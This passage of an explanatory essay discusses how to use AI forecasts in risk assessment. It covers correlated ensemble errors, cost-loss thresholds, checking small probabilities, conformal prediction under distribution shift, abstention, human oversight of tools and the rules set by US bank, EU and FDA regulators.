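Combining many AI forecasts helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. If n forecasts have errors with equal variance s² and a correlation of r between each pair, the error of their mean has variance

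s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging ten forecasts cuts the error variance by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 18% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, even averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the variance by just under 20%.

The bots' errors are likely to be correlated because many bots use models from the same few companies, and both the spring winner and Metaculus's best bot used the same news service, AskNews. The developer of the highest-placed open-source bot included xAI's Grok because its errors were less correlated with the other models'. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Weak bots probably explain more of that drop than shared errors do, but the result shows that adding forecasters doesn't make up for a lack of good ones.

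Human experts can share blind spots too, and their tournament record also has too few rare events, so these problems are not a reason to trust them over models on disasters. FRI is trying a different test with Freeciv, a strategy game whose saved positions researchers can replay many times. Astral Codex Ten describes it mainly as a way to check conditional and causal forecasts, because researchers can change one thing and see what follows. The same method could check small probabilities. If a model correctly gives a city a 1% chance of collapse, replaying the position 10,000 times should produce about 100 collapses.

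## Using such forecasts in risk assessment

An error in a forecast probability does harm only if it leads someone to a worse decision. That depends on how much protection costs and how much loss it prevents.

### When an error changes the decision

Suppose a warehouse owner can pay 20,000 for barriers that would prevent a flood loss of 1,000,000. If a flood has probability p, going without barriers costs p × 1,000,000 on average. The barriers are therefore worth buying when

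p > cost / loss = 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%

If a model gives a 1% chance, the owner does nothing. But if floods follow 5% of such forecasts, doing nothing costs 50,000 on average, compared with 20,000 for the barriers. Other errors cost less or nothing at all:

| Model's probability | True frequency | Owner's choice | Average cost | Cost of the best choice | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
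| 1% | 5% | No barriers | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | No barriers | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | Barriers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 3% | 1% | Barriers | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A forecast of 0.1% instead of 1.5% is a fifteenfold error, but it doesn't change the decision here because both figures are below the 2% threshold. It would change the decision of a neighbour who could protect the same property for 5,000, because her threshold is 0.5%. It would also matter to an insurer, who sets a premium from the probability itself and so loses money on any understatement.

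Overstating the risk wastes at most the 20,000 spent on barriers, while understating it can cost up to 980,000. When protection is cheap compared with the loss, an assessor should therefore worry most about probabilities that are too low.

The 2% threshold assumes that the barriers always work. If they prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 4%. The rule minimises average cost, which suits an owner with many warehouses. An owner who would go bankrupt after one flood should count the loss at more than its money value, which lowers the threshold.

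### How many cases it takes to check a small probability

An owner who knows that floods occur 5% of the time when the model forecasts a 1% chance can use 5% instead. To know this, she needs a record of similar forecasts and their outcomes.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a record with no events rules out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. The number of cases required is roughly 3/p:

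| Rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no events |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single event among the cases raises the last figure to about 4,740.

Even an accurate model will usually fail this test. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no events in 2,995 cases is only 5%. If the rate is 0.01%, the chance is still only 74%.

A yearly flood forecast for one town would take about 3,000 years to produce enough cases. A hundred towns would take 30 years, but only if their floods were independent. If floods always hit ten towns at once, 3,000 yearly forecasts provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones, which can rule out a rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Conditions also have to stay the same. Thirty years of river data may be a poor guide to the next thirty if the climate, the riverbank or the model has changed.

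The assessor may not need to verify the model's exact figure. A record of 500 independent cases without a flood puts the rate below about 0.6%, which is enough to justify leaving out the barriers if the threshold is 2%. The same record isn't enough for a dam whose failure would cost 100 million and could be prevented for 20,000. The threshold there is 0.02%, and no realistic record of forecasts could show that the rate is below it, so the assessor would have to rely on physical reasoning or a wide safety margin.

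### Conformal prediction

For a quantity such as tomorrow's river level, an assessor can ask for a range instead of a single value. Conformal prediction is a way to build such ranges around any model's forecasts. The common version has four steps:

1. Train the model on some of the past cases and set the others aside for calibration.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each calibration case.
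3. Sort the errors. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, add that error to the forecast and subtract it from the forecast.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres and the model forecasts a level of 3.1 metres, the range is 2.3 to 3.9 metres.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces wider ranges.

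The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 10% of days are stormy, ranges that always contain the river level on calm days but never on stormy days still meet a 90% target. The method is also little use for rare yes-or-no events. If floods happen on 0.1% of days, predicting "no flood" every day is right 99.9% of the time, which meets the 90% target but never warns of a flood.

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ from old ones. *SteelAgent* (2026), which predicts the strength of steel, tested 90% ranges from a model built from decision trees. The ranges contained the true strength in 37.6% to 91.0% of cases, depending on which data the researchers held out. The worst result came from holding out an entire data source. The average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, so a user couldn't have detected the failure from the ranges alone.

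Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, and found similar failures on three. The outcomes were categories, so the method produced lists of possible answers instead of ranges. Lee trained decision-tree models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on later data. The lists were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but did so 12%, 14% and 22% of the time on the three tasks that failed, and between 73% and 99.9% of the time on the other five. On the three that failed, the models became more confident as they became less accurate.

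For at least two of the failed tasks, the most influential feature was the sales document number, which looks like a spurious cue. Hardly any of these numbers appeared in both the training and test periods. Lee proposes checking beforehand how much of a model's output depends on its single most influential feature. This measure correlated with the loss of coverage at 0.83 for the main type of model, but at only 0.43 for a neural network. With eight tasks, the latter result was not statistically significant, so assessors shouldn't rely on the measure for networks yet.

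### Adjusting the ranges as conditions change

If the mix of inputs changes but their relation to outcomes doesn't, the assessor can reweight the calibration cases, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. Suppose wet days make up 10% of the calibration cases but 40% of the new ones. Each wet day then gets a weight of 4 and each dry day a weight of 2/3. Reweighting requires a good estimate of the new mix, and it can't help with a kind of day that never occurred in the calibration data.

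Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the ranges after each outcome. Let α be the share of misses that the user accepts, such as 10%, and let αₜ be the share that the method aims for at time t. After each outcome,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

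Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target whatever happens to the data. With these settings, the share is within 181/T of the target after T forecasts. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point therefore takes 18,100 forecasts, or about 50 years of daily forecasts. This is a worst case, and the share usually converges faster on real data. But after a sudden change, the method could miss up to 23 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero and the range becomes unlimited. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) rightly calls the long-run guarantee weaker than the original one, because it covers the average over a stream of forecasts and not the next forecast.

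In tests on share prices, the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year windows, while fixed ranges failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four shares they displayed because the fixed ranges failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. They also simulated the 2020 US election night by releasing about 3,000 counties' results from east to west. Unlike the adaptive ranges, the fixed ones lost coverage whenever the count reached a new time zone.

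On Lee's three failed tasks, the adaptive method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points, but for one of them it did so by listing 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. A list that long has some value because it shows how uncertain the model is, but it is too broad to use for planning.

The method also needs outcomes to arrive soon after each forecast. River levels do, whereas a ten-year loan may take years to default.

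### Unfamiliar inputs, abstention and monitoring

Before any outcomes arrive, an assessor can check whether new inputs resemble the training data. For a batch of inputs, the assessor can train a classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. If it does much better than chance, the inputs have changed. For a single case, the assessor can measure its distance from the training cases, or how much the members of a deep ensemble disagree about it, and flag the case if the result exceeds a limit set on familiar data. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks because it can approach 100% even on inputs far from the training data.

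These checks detect changes in the inputs, which do not always make predictions worse. Standard detectors flagged all eight of Lee's tasks, including the one that lost only 0.1 points of coverage, and the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the size of the loss. The checks also miss pure concept drift, because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

For weather, a simpler and perhaps more useful check is to review any forecast close to the record, even if it doesn't exceed it, because the single-value models tended to level off near old records.

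A system can also abstain, leaving difficult cases to someone else. Suppose the warehouse owner can pay a hydrologist 5,000 to find out for certain whether a flood is coming. She then buys barriers only if one is, so her average total cost is 5,000 + p × 20,000. This is the cheapest choice when p is between about 0.5% and 75%. The model that gave 1% instead of 5% would now do no harm, because she would hire the hydrologist at either figure. A model that gave 0.1% would still do harm, because she would neither hire the hydrologist nor buy barriers.

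Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested abstention with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the model answered nearly all of them, its error rate was 23.6%. Accepting only its confident answers cut the error rate to 9.4%, but only 63.7% of the questions were then answered. When Ortiz reduced the number of video frames from 18 to 6, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the available evidence.

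That seems too strong. By Ortiz's own figures, the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9% on the reduced videos, and the model answered 53.7% of the questions. It abstained more often, and the answers it gave were about as reliable as before. But this is only one model and one kind of missing information, and a broken spurious cue could leave a model highly confident in wrong answers, as in the earlier two-cue example.

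If a forecasting system can abstain, the fallback must be able to handle the cases it refers. A system that normally refers 1% of 1,000 daily cases to experts gives them ten to review. In an unusual storm it might refer 400, when the experts are busiest.

*SteelAgent* suggests monitoring coverage once outcomes arrive. Suppose the assessor raises an alarm when 90% ranges miss at least 20 of the last 100 cases. If coverage is still 90% and the cases are independent, this happens in about 0.2% of 100-case windows. If coverage collapses to 38%, the alarm will typically sound after about 20 new outcomes. If it slips only to 85%, about one window in ten triggers the alarm, so the problem could go undetected for a long time.

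The record used to check forecasts should describe the hazard as well as the damage. If barriers keep the water out, a correct flood warning will look like a false alarm in a record that lists only losses.

### Running two kinds of model side by side

ECMWF has run AIFS, its learned weather model, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same arrangement. Learned models tend to share errors, so comparing one with a physics-based model should reveal more errors than comparing it with another learned model.

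Someone still has to decide how to combine the forecasts when the models disagree. If the learned ensemble puts the chance of a flood at 1% and the physics-based one puts it at 5%, weighting them equally gives 3%, and the warehouse owner buys barriers. Giving the learned ensemble 80% of the weight lowers the result to 1.8%, and she doesn't buy them. The weights should reflect past accuracy in similar cases, but for rare floods there may be too few cases to estimate the weights.

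She could instead buy barriers whenever either model's forecast exceeds 2%. This would save money as long as floods follow more than 2% of the cases in which only one forecast exceeds that threshold, so most of the extra alarms could be false.

### Whether people correct a wrong model

Organisations often present a human decision-maker as the final safeguard. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a tool that Toronto used to predict when a beach would be safe for swimming. Its developer claimed more than 90% accuracy, but on most days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open based on the tool's assessments. The city's earlier method, a daily test for bacteria, had been more accurate.

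A tool for forecasting water safety can be 90% accurate and still miss every dangerous day. This happens if the water is safe on 90% of days and the tool always predicts safe water.

Officials replied that a human always made the final decision, but they didn't answer questions about how often that person had overruled the tool. They also hadn't checked its accuracy over the summer. A person who never overrules a tool adds no protection, and has little reason to overrule it without seeing daily outcomes.

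Overriding a model more often doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 50 wrong. A person who reverses 100 of the forecasts at random will correct about five errors and create about 95 new ones, leaving about 140. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them reverse wrong forecasts. If one kind of error is far worse than the other, the person should lean towards avoiding it, for the same reason that the owner buys barriers at 3%.

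The article cites Ben Green's argument that human oversight legitimises faulty tools and gives a false sense of security. The Toronto case fits this argument, but the authors chose cases because they had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often oversight fails. People can also have information that a model lacks, as doctors did with the asthma rule. The argument is best taken as a reason to measure how well oversight works, by recording the model's forecast, the person's decision and the outcome for every case. Where false alarms are common, as with the sepsis alerts, the records should also include how many alerts people ignored.

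### What regulators ask for

On 17 April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound practice as testing a model on data from other periods, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. It also covers models that banks buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank that follows this advice has a good chance of noticing overconfident default probabilities.

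But the guidance isn't enforceable, although the regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers an ordinary neural network that predicts defaults but not a large language model doing the same job, because it excludes generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to request information about banks' use of such systems.

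CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, citing unnamed sources, reports that examiners were questioning banks about AI in lending by June. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for examining generative AI and AI agents. The framework adds no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge risk by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced one that drafts memos. This advice is sensible for the same reason as the cost-loss rule.

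Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their use. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and, if the system keeps learning, reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a provider might declare a good AUC for a model whose probabilities are ten times too low.

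These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

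The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses a different risk, that retraining can make an approved medical device worse. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the intended changes, how it will test them and what harm they could do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan controls changes to the model, but a model can also fail because the patient population has changed.

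The three sets of rules would therefore catch different failures:

| Failure | US bank guidance | Article 15 | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident probabilities | Likely, if the bank compares them with outcomes | Only if the provider's tests include calibration | Only if the plan tests calibration after an update |
| A cue that fails in a new period | Likely, through testing on other periods and monitoring | Possibly, through robustness tests | Unlikely if the model itself hasn't changed |
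| Outcomes shaped by earlier decisions | Unlikely, since a bank never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Possibly, if the system keeps learning | Unlikely, if the test data have the same flaw |
| An update that makes the model worse | Likely, if the bank validates the new version | Possibly, through the duty to maintain accuracy | Likely, since this is the plan's main purpose |

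Many forecasts people use in risk assessment fall outside all three. Zillow Offers bought houses with its own money, so it was neither lending nor selling a medical device. A city that relies on a learned weather model for its heat alerts would probably have to set its own tests too.
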